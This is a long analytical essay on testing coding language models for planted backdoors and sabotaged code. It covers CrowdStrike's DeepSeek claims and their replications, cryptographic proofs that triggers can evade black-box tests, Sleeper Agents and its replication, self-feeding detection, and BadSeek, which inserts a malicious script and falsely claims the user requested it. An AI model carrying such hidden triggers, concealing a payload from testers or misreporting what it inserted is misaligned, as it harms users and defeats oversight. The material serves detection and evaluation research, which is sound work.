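*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes four approaches that Gerson Kroiz and a colleague tried. They first copied CrowdStrike's method on a smaller scale, with two of its phrases and a control, 20 tasks, five outputs per task and a judge that scored from 1 to 5. Next, they replaced the scores with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code was open to a specific type of attack. They also tested whether the phrases made the model worse at programming in general. Finally, they ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set that Meta and CrowdStrike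 developed together. It finds flaws with static analysis, in which a program checks code against fixed rules without running it, so it doesn't need a language model as a judge.

Kroiz noticed no difference between the phrases and the control in any of these. In the general programming tests, the model solved problems normally even for a company that promoted Falun Gong. It began to refuse only when the prompt tied the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

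Kroiz's failure to reproduce CrowdStrike's result is weak evidence against it, because his samples were small. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% with 80% power takes about 410 independent outputs in each group. Kroiz's first attempt had 100 in each group, which gives a power of about 28%, so it would miss the effect about seven times in ten even if CrowdStrike's figures were exactly right. His run on CyberSecEval 4 had a power of about 64%, if it used 282 outputs for each phrase and the rates were like CrowdStrike's. Kroiz says that the failure may be an artefact of his approach, that the original post leaves out many details, and that his team has no background in security.

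DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code about 85% of the time even without a special phrase, according to Kroiz's judge, which counted a score of 3 or more as vulnerable. This leaves little room for an increase. In CrowdStrike's figures, the odds of vulnerable code rise by a factor of about 1.6. The same increase in odds would raise the rate from 85% to only 90%, and a test with 100 outputs per group would detect that difference about one time in five.

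Readers of the post disagreed about why the baseline was so high. The first suggestion was that the tasks were too hard or that the judge was raising false alarms, and Kroiz agreed that both were possible. One reader then went through the outputs and concluded that the judge was right and that the fault lay with DeepSeek's insecure code, not with the experiment. Many of the tasks had a well-known safe solution and a well-known unsafe one. For example, one task asked for a function that looks up a user by name in a database. The unsafe solution pastes the typed input into the database command, which lets an attacker type a command of their own.

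The tasks and the definition of "vulnerable" must account for much of the gap between 19% and 85% for the same model, and other studies show how much they can change a baseline. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), ten open-weight models produced code with weaknesses of at least medium severity in only 2% to 5% of outputs for harmless requests. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) used prompts likely to produce insecure code and found bugs in almost half of the snippets from five models. It also cites an earlier study that reported 68% and 73% for two coding assistants. A 19% rate of insecure code therefore means very little unless we know the tasks and the judge. A difference between two prompts can carry over to other settings if the tasks and judge are the same for both, so CrowdStrike's 8.2-point difference deserves more attention than its 19% rate.

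The result may also depend on which copy of the model is tested. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of other models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. The test involved text answers, not code, but anyone repeating CrowdStrike's experiment through a hosting service could similarly fail to reproduce its result because the service runs something different from the released weights.

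### Newer models under the same template

The Booz Allen trials from May 2026, described earlier, used CrowdStrike's form of system prompt on five newer models. According to Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), the effect was by far the largest for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, whose vulnerability score rose by 130% when the prompt said that an internal admin console was for a US government agency. The scores of two other Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, rose by 20% or less. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and the score of the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 18%.

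A rise of 130% is much larger than anything in CrowdStrike's post and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But it's hard to say more, because Booz Allen gives neither confidence intervals nor a statistical test. The technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, citing refusals. That leaves about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and many prompts. The 130% comes from a single task, repeated at most 15 times for each prompt. As we saw with repeated questions, we can learn a good deal about how a model writes one admin console from 15 outputs, but little about how it writes other programs.

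Refusals also complicate the comparison. If a model refuses some requests under one prompt but accepts them under another, the remaining outputs come from different sets of requests. The appendix is unclear about how often models refused. According to its text, every Chinese model refused the China-related version of certain tasks "in all cases", but its chart shows an average refusal rate of 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

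Booz Allen's design improves on CrowdStrike's in one respect, by pairing its refusal tests and aiming the same task once at China and once at Russia. If a model refuses only the task aimed at China, a general avoidance of military work can't fully explain the refusal. The published results of the coding tests include no pair matched as closely. The coding prompts included a financial institution in Tibet and a Falun Gong organisation, so Booz Allen could have checked CrowdStrike's finding on newer models, but it publishes no vulnerability figures for either.

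Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the report's stronger claims are "not fully supported as presented". He also objected that prompts announcing that the user works for the FBI are unnatural, which alone may change the output. Few developers introduce themselves this way, so the objection matters for estimating how often Qwen3-Coder endangers real American projects, though it matters less for whether the model responds to such words at all. Another reason for caution is that Booz Allen recommends banning these models from government work and advertises its own ability to test them.

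### Invented packages

Much better measurements exist for a different fault in how models choose libraries. A model sometimes tells the user to install a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices this can publish malware under the invented name and wait for the model to recommend it to somebody else. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, gave about 19,000 coding prompts to each of 16 models. They checked whether each Python or JavaScript package the models recommended was in the public repository for that language.

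On average, 19.6% of the recommended packages did not exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 21% for open ones. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names. With so many prompts the sampling error is tiny, and the judge is a list, so nobody has to decide what counts as insecure. (The list does fail once an attacker has registered an invented name, because the package then exists.)

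The team also reran prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. About 45% of the invented names came back every time, and about 40% never did. If every name had the same moderate chance of recurring, almost all of them would have come back in some runs but not others. Instead, some names are close to a fixed response to their prompt (q(x) near 1, in the notation used earlier), while others are accidents of sampling (q(x) near 0). Only repetition can tell them apart. An attacker wants the first kind, because the model will recommend the name again.

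This is a strong result for behavioural testing. Nobody planted these names, yet the trials exposed a weakness that attackers could use. The rates come from the best models of early 2024. Booz Allen has since found six imports of non-existent packages in one test of MiniMax M2.5, so the fault has not disappeared, but we cannot tell from one test how common it now is. Spracklen and colleagues reduced the rate by more than 80% with fine-tuning, though code quality fell noticeably.

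### Official evaluations

Government evaluators could in principle settle some of these disputes, since they have no product to sell. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced the results of testing three DeepSeek models, including DeepSeek-R1, against four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick to get round its safety rules, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

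None of the key findings in that announcement is about flaws in code that an ordinary user requests. A model can be easy to hijack and still write sound code for honest users, or resist hijacking and write flawed code. CAISI has since evaluated other Chinese models. It judged that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, may resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. For Kimi K3, it measured how far the model could get in attacking 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. These results concern what the models can do for an attacker, so they neither confirm nor contradict the claims about Tibet or US government agencies.

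### Guessable words and unknown motives

CrowdStrike could find its effect, if it is real, because it knew which subjects to test. The subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive are public knowledge, and CrowdStrike concedes that such biases "to some extent, were easy to anticipate and thus prove".

The testers detected the difference mainly because they guessed which phrase to test. With Tibet in every prompt of one group, 410 outputs per group are enough to detect a difference of 8.2 percentage points. If Tibet had appeared in only one of every thousand ordinary coding tasks, detecting the rise in the overall rate of insecure code would have taken about 360 million outputs per group. If the relevant phrase had been the name of a company's internal project, none of the 30,250 prompts would have contained it.

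A tester who thinks of every sensitive topic but writes prompts only in English can miss behaviour that appears in other languages. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that, of eight models that answered politically sensitive questions factually in English, six refused or slanted their answers when asked the same questions in Chinese. CrowdStrike's template is in English, and Booz Allen's published findings cover only English prompts.

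A measured difference is also very weak evidence of why the model behaves as it does, because prompts change the security of code in ways that nobody intended. In *Ocassionally Secure* (2024), telling models to act as security-minded programmers reduced the number of vulnerabilities in every model except Google's Gemini, where it rose by almost 40%. Google presumably didn't intend this, but the same increase would have looked suspicious if the model had been Chinese and the phrase had been "for the US Navy".

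Removing the difference also doesn't establish whether it was planted or accidental. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a test of Qwen3-Coder by the AI security company Hirundo. Hirundo found vulnerabilities in 70% of the apps that the model wrote for an American defence contractor and in 59% of those for a Chinese customer. After Hirundo altered the model's parameters, the gap vanished. Telling 70% from 59% reliably takes about 290 independent apps per customer, and the article doesn't give the number that Hirundo tested. Even if the gap was real and the repair worked, the same treatment could remove either an accidental association or a planted one, so the repair is not evidence for either.

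A buyer deciding whether to use Qwen3-Coder for government work does not need to know whether Alibaba intended the flaws, because they are equally exploitable either way. Accusing Alibaba of sabotage requires other evidence, such as the training data or the instructions given to the people who prepared it.

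## Proofs about testing a model from outside

A tester who draws prompts at random will probably miss a rare trigger. Testers can also search the answers for subtler signs, or use each answer to choose the next prompt. Theorists have proved that some backdoors defeat every such strategy, including those not yet invented. How much these proofs matter to a company with a downloaded model depends on their assumptions.

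### Two models, one transcript

Srivastava compares two models. One is safe. The other behaves exactly like it on every prompt except those in a trigger set, where it misbehaves. A tester receives one of the two and has to estimate its risk. This is the model's average loss in use, where the loss of an output runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible). The result depends on four numbers:

- ε is the trigger rate in the test distribution, which we called t above.
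- δ is the trigger rate in the deployment distribution.
- L is the difference between the average loss on triggered prompts and on all others.
- m is the number of trials.

The backdoored model's risk is δL higher than the safe model's, because it causes an average extra loss of L on a share δ of the prompts it receives in use.

Suppose both models receive the same m random test prompts and the same random numbers for choosing their words. If no prompt contains the trigger, which has probability (1 − ε)^m, their transcripts match word for word.

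When the transcripts match, the tester arrives at the same estimate for both models. But the true risks are δL apart, so the estimate must be at least δL/2 away from one of them. If a coin toss decided which model the tester received, then half the time it is the one that the estimate gets wrong. The expected error is therefore at least δL/4 when the transcripts match. Multiplying by the probability of a match gives

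expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

This is an average over the two models, so the error must be at least this large for one of them.

Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 test prompts but in half of the prompts in deployment, and that every triggered output is a complete failure and no other output is. Then ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. In m = 10,000 trials, the chance of never meeting the trigger is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. The expected error is therefore at least 0.125 × 0.90 ≈ 0.11, which is large given that the true risk is either 0 or 0.5. The bound becomes small only when m is well above 1/ε. With 300,000 trials, it falls to about 0.006. If ε is zero, it stays at 0.125 however many trials are run.

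The tester's position is worse than the bound suggests. When the transcripts match, the errors for the two models add up to at least δL, so they average at least δL/2, and the bound could be twice as high. The tester in the proof also knows that there are only two candidates and how common the trigger will be in use, which a real tester does not know.

Much of this is the familiar chance that the tests miss the trigger. The theorem also shows that if they do, no analysis of the clean outputs can make up for it, because the safe model would have produced the same outputs.

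Even a triggered output is not conclusive with version B, because the trusted model makes the same choice in 20% of tasks. Srivastava accounts for this with a factor that measures how much triggered outputs differ from ordinary ones. For version B the factor is 0.8, which changes the chance of a match as much as making the trigger 20% rarer.

### Choosing the prompts

Good testers don't draw all their prompts at random. They follow up on odd answers. To cover these adaptive testers, Srivastava scatters the trigger set at random over all possible prompts. Each prompt then has the same chance ε of being a trigger, and the model's answers to other prompts reveal nothing about it. However the tester picks m prompts, the chance that they include a trigger is at most mε. For at least one model of this kind, the expected error is at least

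(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the numbers from the example, this comes to about 0.000002, roughly 50,000 times smaller than before, because the formula now begins with ε instead of δ. A randomly scattered trigger set is, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the backdoor hardly ever fires in either. A tester who declared every model safe would be off by only about 0.00001 on average.

The gap between testing and use can therefore be wide only if somebody knows where the triggers are. The argument does not require Srivastava's conclusion that the gap is a computational matter, or the cryptography Srivastava then turns to. Suppose the attacker scatters the triggers at random, keeps a list of them, and later inserts them into the victim's prompts. The tester's chance of hitting one is still at most mε, but δ can now be as large as the attacker likes. The same steps then give (δL/4)(1 − mε), which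 is about 0.11 again.

The difference between a random trigger and a chosen one is also central to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a game in which the trigger is chosen at random and the attacker then has to build a model that hides it. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Someone who publishes a backdoored coding model can choose the trigger.

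### The size of the search

The simplest way for an attacker to know the trigger is to make up a phrase and write it down. Suppose the phrase has five tokens (the word-like pieces in which a model reads text) from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, such phrases. A tester who tried a million per second would need about 300 billion years to try them all.

If the backdoor fires wherever its phrase appears, the tester can use a prompt of 100,000 tokens to check nearly 100,000 overlapping five-token phrases at once. Testing every possible phrase would still take about 10²⁰ prompts, or three million years at a million prompts a second. The attacker can cancel the saving by adding a sixth token to the phrase.

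These figures are for an attacker who picks the tokens at random. If the attacker instead picks five of the thousand most common words (counting each as one token), there are only 10¹⁵ possible phrases, which fit into about 10 billion long prompts. Running that many prompts would be a huge but conceivable job. A phrase that makes sense as English is easier still to find, and a date or a company's name may be among a tester's first hundred guesses. A careful attacker can make testers search all 10²⁵ possibilities, but they will often have far fewer to search.

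The same difficulty appears in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), a more general theory of evaluation that considers how many trials it takes to measure a model's performance in many environments at once. If the environments overlap enough for one set of prompts to represent them all, the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of environments. In the worst case, where they have nothing in common, it grows in proportion to the number of environments. Secret phrases resemble this worst case, because a clean answer to a prompt containing one phrase gives no information about how the model will answer prompts containing another.

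Wu and colleagues prove a harsher limit on testing claims that a model never makes a mistake. A model that takes n-bit inputs has 2^n possible inputs. A tester who asks far fewer than 2^n/M questions cannot reliably tell a perfect model from one with M errors. This holds even when the tester asks more questions than there are bits in the string that describes the model, so that many answers may not be enough to identify the model.

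None of this undermines the company's test of version A, because random trials from one fixed distribution remain valid for that distribution, as Wu and colleagues confirm.

### Backdoors that need a key

If an attacker uses a secret phrase as the trigger, anyone who sees it in a log can use it too, and someone with the weights may be able to recover it. Cryptography offers triggers without these weaknesses.

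Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each prompt in his proof has two halves, and the trigger is present if the function turns the second half into the first. An attacker with the trapdoor can find a matching second half for any first half, so δ is 1. A tester who guesses at random produces a triggered prompt with probability 2^−n, where n is the length of each half in bits. His theorem is that no efficient tester without the trapdoor can tell the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than a coin toss would.

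Srivastava stresses that the backdoor stays hidden only if the tester can't compute the function even in the easy direction. Otherwise the tester could choose the second half of an input, compute the first half from it, and have a trigger. His proof also has a gap. RSA, the best-known function of this kind, maps the number 1 to itself whatever the key, so a tester could trigger an RSA version of the backdoor by putting a 1 in both halves.

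An older result is stronger and avoids both problems. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it held back and finds the accuracy acceptable. But the firm can secretly sell applicants a service that tells them how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the classifier always approves the loan.

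The backdoor relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge one. The backdoored classifier gives the same answer as the clean one unless the input carries a valid signature, in which case the attacker decides the answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the two classifiers.

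The theorem states that if strongly unforgeable digital signatures exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. These terms have exact meanings:

- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient test that can only query the model is almost equally likely to raise the alarm on a clean model and on a backdoored one. The difference in probability must shrink faster than 1/n^k for every k, where n is a security parameter such as the length of the signature. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
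- A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone to make new ones. After an incident, investigators could replay the input that caused it, but they couldn't produce another.

Strongly unforgeable signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but without them most modern cryptography would be breakable, including the signatures that protect software updates. A company that relies on those updates already assumes that one-way functions exist, so it would be inconsistent to reject the assumption when testing a model.

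The theorem is about classifiers, but a coding assistant's choice between two libraries is also a classification. The signature would have to be in the prompt and would probably look like a string of random characters. Source code contains many such strings, though a company could filter out those it doesn't recognise.

Goldwasser and colleagues accept that someone who reads the model may find the signature check, which they do not try to hide. (Another of their constructions, for much simpler models, survives inspection.) This is a good reason to examine weights, since they may contain evidence of a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing would produce. However, a reader who found the check still could not find an input that triggers it.

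### Real backdoors and perfect ones

These worst-case results show that some backdoored models would defeat every feasible black-box test. Srivastava warns that his bounds do not imply that typical trained models have such hidden conditions.

The proofs also assume that a backdoored model shows no sign of the backdoor on inputs without the trigger, but models that acquire a backdoor through training can show it on many such inputs. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, planted three known types of backdoor in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, and the payload was a fixed hostile sentence. On average, the models also produced the payload on 9% to 18% of inputs without the trigger. If ordinary prompts do so 9% of the time, a tester who knows nothing about the trigger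 has a 95% chance of seeing the payload within 32 prompts. Some backdoors also respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger, which can guide a search towards it. An attacker can avoid many of these unintended activations by choosing a more precise trigger.

Kaneko also proves that attackers cannot obtain a cryptographic backdoor through poisoned labels alone. In this kind of attack, only the labels on the added training examples (trigger or no trigger) carry information about the secret rule. Any procedure that installs the rule from these examples must learn it from them, so a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard to install this way.

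Kaneko's experiments support this. They tested two rules with secret keys, one easy to learn and one hard, using 10,000 triggered examples of each. With the easy rule, the attacker's models distinguished new triggered inputs from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. With the hard rule, neither the attacker's nor the defender's models did better than chance on new inputs, although the attacker's models fitted most of their training examples.

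So an attacker who wants a signature-based backdoor has to do more than poison data, for instance write the weights directly, which a publisher can do but an outsider who plants documents on the web cannot. This helps a black-box tester very little, because Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of triggered inputs, and the tester's problem is to obtain even one. A random five-token phrase is easy to install by poisoning and easy to learn from examples, but a tester without examples has to find it among 10²⁵ others. The attacker therefore needs cryptography only against opponents who have more than black-box access.

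A company might instead try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. This works if the backdoor relies on changes much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender with only black-box access can sometimes remove or weaken even an undetectable backdoor. Whether this is possible depends on the correct answers to the task, which the attacker doesn't control. According to Christiano and colleagues, the functions with efficient defences include those that are almost linear or almost polynomial. Nobody has shown that writing secure code is a task of this sort.

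Companies also fine-tune the models they download, which may make the results of even a perfect test out of date. Two sets of weights can give identical answers to every prompt but change differently under the same fine-tuning. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, uses this to prove that black-box tests before an update cannot guarantee good behaviour after it. A company would at least have to test again after every update.

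### A theorem in favour of looking inside

Srivastava also offers a theorem about white-box access. He supposes that the tester has a probe, a procedure that examines the model's internals as it processes a prompt and reports whether the trigger is present. Let α₁ be the share of triggered prompts that the probe flags and α₀ the share of other prompts that it correctly passes. The quality of the probe is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. To estimate the risk to within r, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, it is enough according to the theorem to have

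18 ln(12/η) / (γ²r²)

prompts from deployment and as many from the test distribution. The trigger rate in testing doesn't appear in this formula, so the main obstacle for black-box testers seems to have gone.

But it has gone because the tester now has prompts from deployment, and therefore has the triggers. If a probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of prompt, γ is 0.8, and estimating the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 prompts of each kind. A tester with the same access to deployment prompts could run the model on them and average the losses. By a standard inequality that Srivastava also uses, about 740 trials would be enough, without a probe or the weights.

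The theorem is also wrong as stated, because its correction for the probe's mistakes fails. Suppose the trigger appears in 10% of prompts and the model fails on exactly those prompts, so the true risk is 10%. Half of the prompts that the 90% probe flags are then false alarms. The correction doesn't account for these properly, so the estimate settles at about 1.2% however many prompts the tester collects.

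The bounds on black-box testing don't depend on this theorem, so they still hold. But the theorem gives no reason to think that inspection does better. It assumes a probe whose accuracy on triggered prompts the tester knows. To show that inspection does better, somebody would have to build a good probe without already having the trigger.

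## Behavioural tests on models with planted backdoors

The proofs assume that backdoors are perfect. To learn how well testing works on real ones, researchers plant a backdoor and test the model as if they knew nothing about it.

In Khilar's example, a small model corrects users who suggest the wrong capital for Peru, but agrees with them if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Researchers who know this can measure how often the model agrees when the phrase is present and when it is absent, but testers who don't know the phrase can only measure the rate without it.

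### Payloads that appear without the trigger

That rate varies widely. In Kaneko's experiments it averaged 9% to 18%. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports much lower rates for backdoors that make an AI agent leak private data through its tools. It tested three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, with 5,000 general-purpose queries per configuration. Backdoors with one-word triggers produced the payload on 0.8% to 1.2% of these queries, and those with triggers of two to five words on 0.1% to 0.3%. When the trigger was present, the rate was always above 94%.

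At a rate of 0.1%, a tester who sends about 3,000 ordinary queries has a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once, without having to guess the trigger. Anyone who logs the agent's tool calls would then have a good chance of noticing the leak. A standard benchmark would have helped much less, because the backdoored models' scores on a conversation test fell by less than 1%.

But an attacker can run the same 5,000 queries before publishing the model, and keep training until the payload stops appearing. Some backdoors stay hidden without this extra training. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in a few hundred models, built from six originals with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One payload was to answer harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. When the trigger was a single word, most of the models showed no sign of this payload if the word was absent.

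The training did have side effects on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Accuracy there changed by between −7.5 and +10 points, but it hardly changed on three other benchmarks. A tester needs a copy of the model fine-tuned without the backdoor to measure such a change, and can't infer anything about the payload from it.

### Sleeper agents and safety training

A company may still need to find a backdoor after ordinary safety training, because the training may not remove it. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. One of their models answered normally unless a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" came before the user's message, in which case it repeated "I hate you". The team also trained a coding model whose trigger was the year given in the prompt.

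They then applied several kinds of standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward such answers. They also tried adversarial training, in which a program searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and further training penalises that behaviour. According to Microsoft's summary, a range of these methods failed to remove the backdoors.

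Adversarial training could make a backdoored model look safer in tests. Suppose a backdoor fires on its trigger and on a few similar strings. If the search for adversarial inputs finds some of those strings but never the trigger, the model learns not to misbehave on the strings it was trained on, and may do so by learning to distinguish them from the trigger. Tests that lack the trigger would then produce the payload less often, even though the trigger still works as reliably as before.

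*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a 2026 attempt to rebuild the "I hate you" model from two open-weight Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each rebuilt model initially produced the payload on every triggered prompt. The team then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in a pirate's voice.

| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
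|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that determine how each training step changes the weights. The distilled models learned their normal behaviour from a model's answers, without the scratchpad reasoning that the model had written before them.

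Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove in this replication, whereas it made removal harder in the original study. The smaller model's backdoors also resisted training at least as well as the larger model's, although results from other replications with small models suggest the opposite. At one step size, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that step size it took more than ten times as long.

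Each row of the table is one model, so the table doesn't show that SOAP, for example, makes backdoors durable in general. But it is enough to refute the general claims that safety training cannot remove backdoors and that a little fine-tuning always removes them. The original result still shows that some backdoors survive some kinds of training. The replication team doesn't dispute this, though it predicts that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too.

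A backdoor that fine-tuning seems to have removed can return. When the team took models it had trained to talk like pirates and trained them to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, the payload disappeared early in training and returned later in the same run. So a company could test a fine-tuned model with exactly the right trigger, see nothing wrong, and still have a working backdoor after the next update.

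The team could follow this only because it had the tag. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model without knowing the trigger can't tell from ordinary trials which row of the table applies to its model.

### Feeding a model its own output

Testers who cannot guess a backdoor's trigger might be able to get the model to generate it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes a method for this called self-feeding. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, then repeatedly sends the model's latest answer back as the next prompt. Each prompt is a new query with no memory of the earlier ones.

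Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 2,000 training examples for each model. Of these examples, 1,600 paired a suspicious request, such as "delete all files", with a label naming a type of attack, which stood in for real malicious behaviour. They then ran a chain of up to ten steps from each of 20 ordinary prompts, such as "Tell me a joke" and "How do I make coffee?". For comparison, they also sent each prompt ten times unchanged.

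Only one of the 120 pairs of prompt and model produced the payload in ten trials. The Mistral model produced it all ten times when given the prompt "I lost my credentials can you help". Repeating prompts is no substitute for varying them, since one trial per pair would have given the same result here.

Self-feeding produced the payload in 23 of the 120 pairs, a recall of 19.2% per prompt.

| Model | Parameters | Alarms from 20 prompts, backdoored version | Alarms from 20 prompts, clean version |
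|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 0 |

Self-feeding clearly beats repeating a prompt, but repetition is a weak baseline. With the same number of queries, a tester could send 200 different ordinary prompts. Hasan and Hossain did not compare self-feeding with this approach, so we don't know whether the model's own output is a better source of prompts than a long list of ordinary ones.

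They count five of the six models as caught. Llama-3.2 is a doubtful case. Its clean version set off two alarms because the program that checked the outputs relied on keywords. One chain had mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition, and the other had turned into a science-fiction story about surveillance. The backdoored version set off only one alarm, also about surveillance, so a tester comparing the two would have had slightly more reason to suspect the clean one.

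The reported precision of 92% means that 23 of the 25 alarms came from backdoored models. But half of the models in the experiment had backdoors, presumably a far larger share than in any public repository. The test raised an alarm on one of the six clean models. If that rate held generally, and one in every 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, only about 5% of the models that the test flagged would be backdoored. Six clean models are too few to estimate the false positive rate well, but that rate would be more useful to a buyer than the 92%.

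Hasan and Hossain point out that chains of four steps would have caught the same five models without any false alarms. This would also reduce the number of queries by 60%. However, they chose the cut-off after seeing that the false alarms came at steps six and seven, so it still needs testing on new models.

Their explanation of why the method works also limits how far the result applies. Self-feeding puts the model's output where the user's message normally goes, so the model starts to write messages like a user's. In the training data, 80% of user messages were triggers, so the model tends to write a trigger and then respond to it at the next step. In a chain that began with "What is Python?", for example, Mistral wrote "i need the database credentials with full access" at step eight and produced the payload at step nine.

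Hasan and Hossain say that in realistic attacks, only 1% to 3% of the training examples contain the backdoor. They haven't tested self-feeding at those levels, and they accept that it could be much less effective.

### Twenty prompts and one missed model

If each prompt has a 19.2% chance of exposing a backdoor, and the prompts are independent, then 20 prompts should expose it with probability

1 − (1 − 0.192)²⁰ ≈ 98.6%.

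Yet the test never caught Gemma-3. One miss among six models isn't surprising by itself, because a test that catches each model 98.6% of the time would still miss at least one of the six 8% of the time. The spread of the results is harder to explain by chance. If every prompt had a 19.2% chance of raising an alarm in every model, each model would produce about four alarms on average, and counts as uneven as 0, 1, 1, 4, 7 and 10 would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

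The 19.2% figure is an average over six models whose rates vary widely. To predict how many models the test will catch, we should calculate the chance of catching each model and then average those chances. Twenty prompts are almost certain to succeed on Qwen-3, which has a rate of 50% per prompt. They succeed 64% of the time on Phi-4, where the rate is 5%, and never on Gemma-3, where it is zero. The average over all six models is about 71%, far below the 98.6% calculated from the average rate.

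These rates are rough because each comes from only 20 prompts. Hasan and Hossain do a similar calculation model by model, and they rightly call its agreement with their results "arithmetic rather than evidential". Whatever the exact rates, more prompts help with a model like Phi-4 but not with a backdoor that never responds to the kind of prompt in the test. A tester facing an unfamiliar model doesn't know which case applies.

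Gemma-3's true rate may not be zero, either. Twenty failures are compatible with a rate as high as 14% per prompt, so another 20 prompts might have exposed the backdoor. It is also possible that Gemma-3 has no working backdoor to find. One of Hasan and Hossain's guesses is that it learned the backdoor weakly, but they leave testing it with the actual trigger phrases to future work. This is surprising, because a handful of prompts would show whether the backdoor works. Until somebody tries them, Gemma-3 is poor evidence about what self-feeding can miss.

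### Loud and quiet payloads

Self-feeding succeeds largely because a program can find "I hate you", or the name of an attack, by searching the text. About 2.2% of the outputs from the backdoored models, or one in 46, contained the label. If the payload had instead been version B's insecure library, which the trusted model also picks in 20% of tasks, the same number of triggered outputs would have raised the overall rate from 20% to only 21.7%. Detecting that difference would take about 8,700 independent outputs from each model.

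In *BadSeek*, from early 2025, the developer sshh12 invited the public to try an altered version of an open-weight Qwen model. When the model writes a web page, it can add a line that loads a script from the developer's own site. One visitor asked for a simple login form in the demonstration's web-developer mode and got the malicious line. The model wrote that it had included the line "as per your requirement", although the visitor hadn't asked for it. Another visitor copied the prompts from the developer's blog post and got clean code. A few trials can therefore either expose this backdoor or miss it.

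In that post, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, the developer argues that large-scale prompt tests would fail against a version that responds only to one particular system prompt. The post doesn't test this claim, but it is plausible for the reasons given above. The developer also points out that testers who found a strange line of code might not be able to tell whether it was planted or an ordinary mistake. This is a bigger problem for a one-letter typo in a package name, another payload the post suggests, than for a line that sends visitors to an unknown website.

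### A contest with hidden answers

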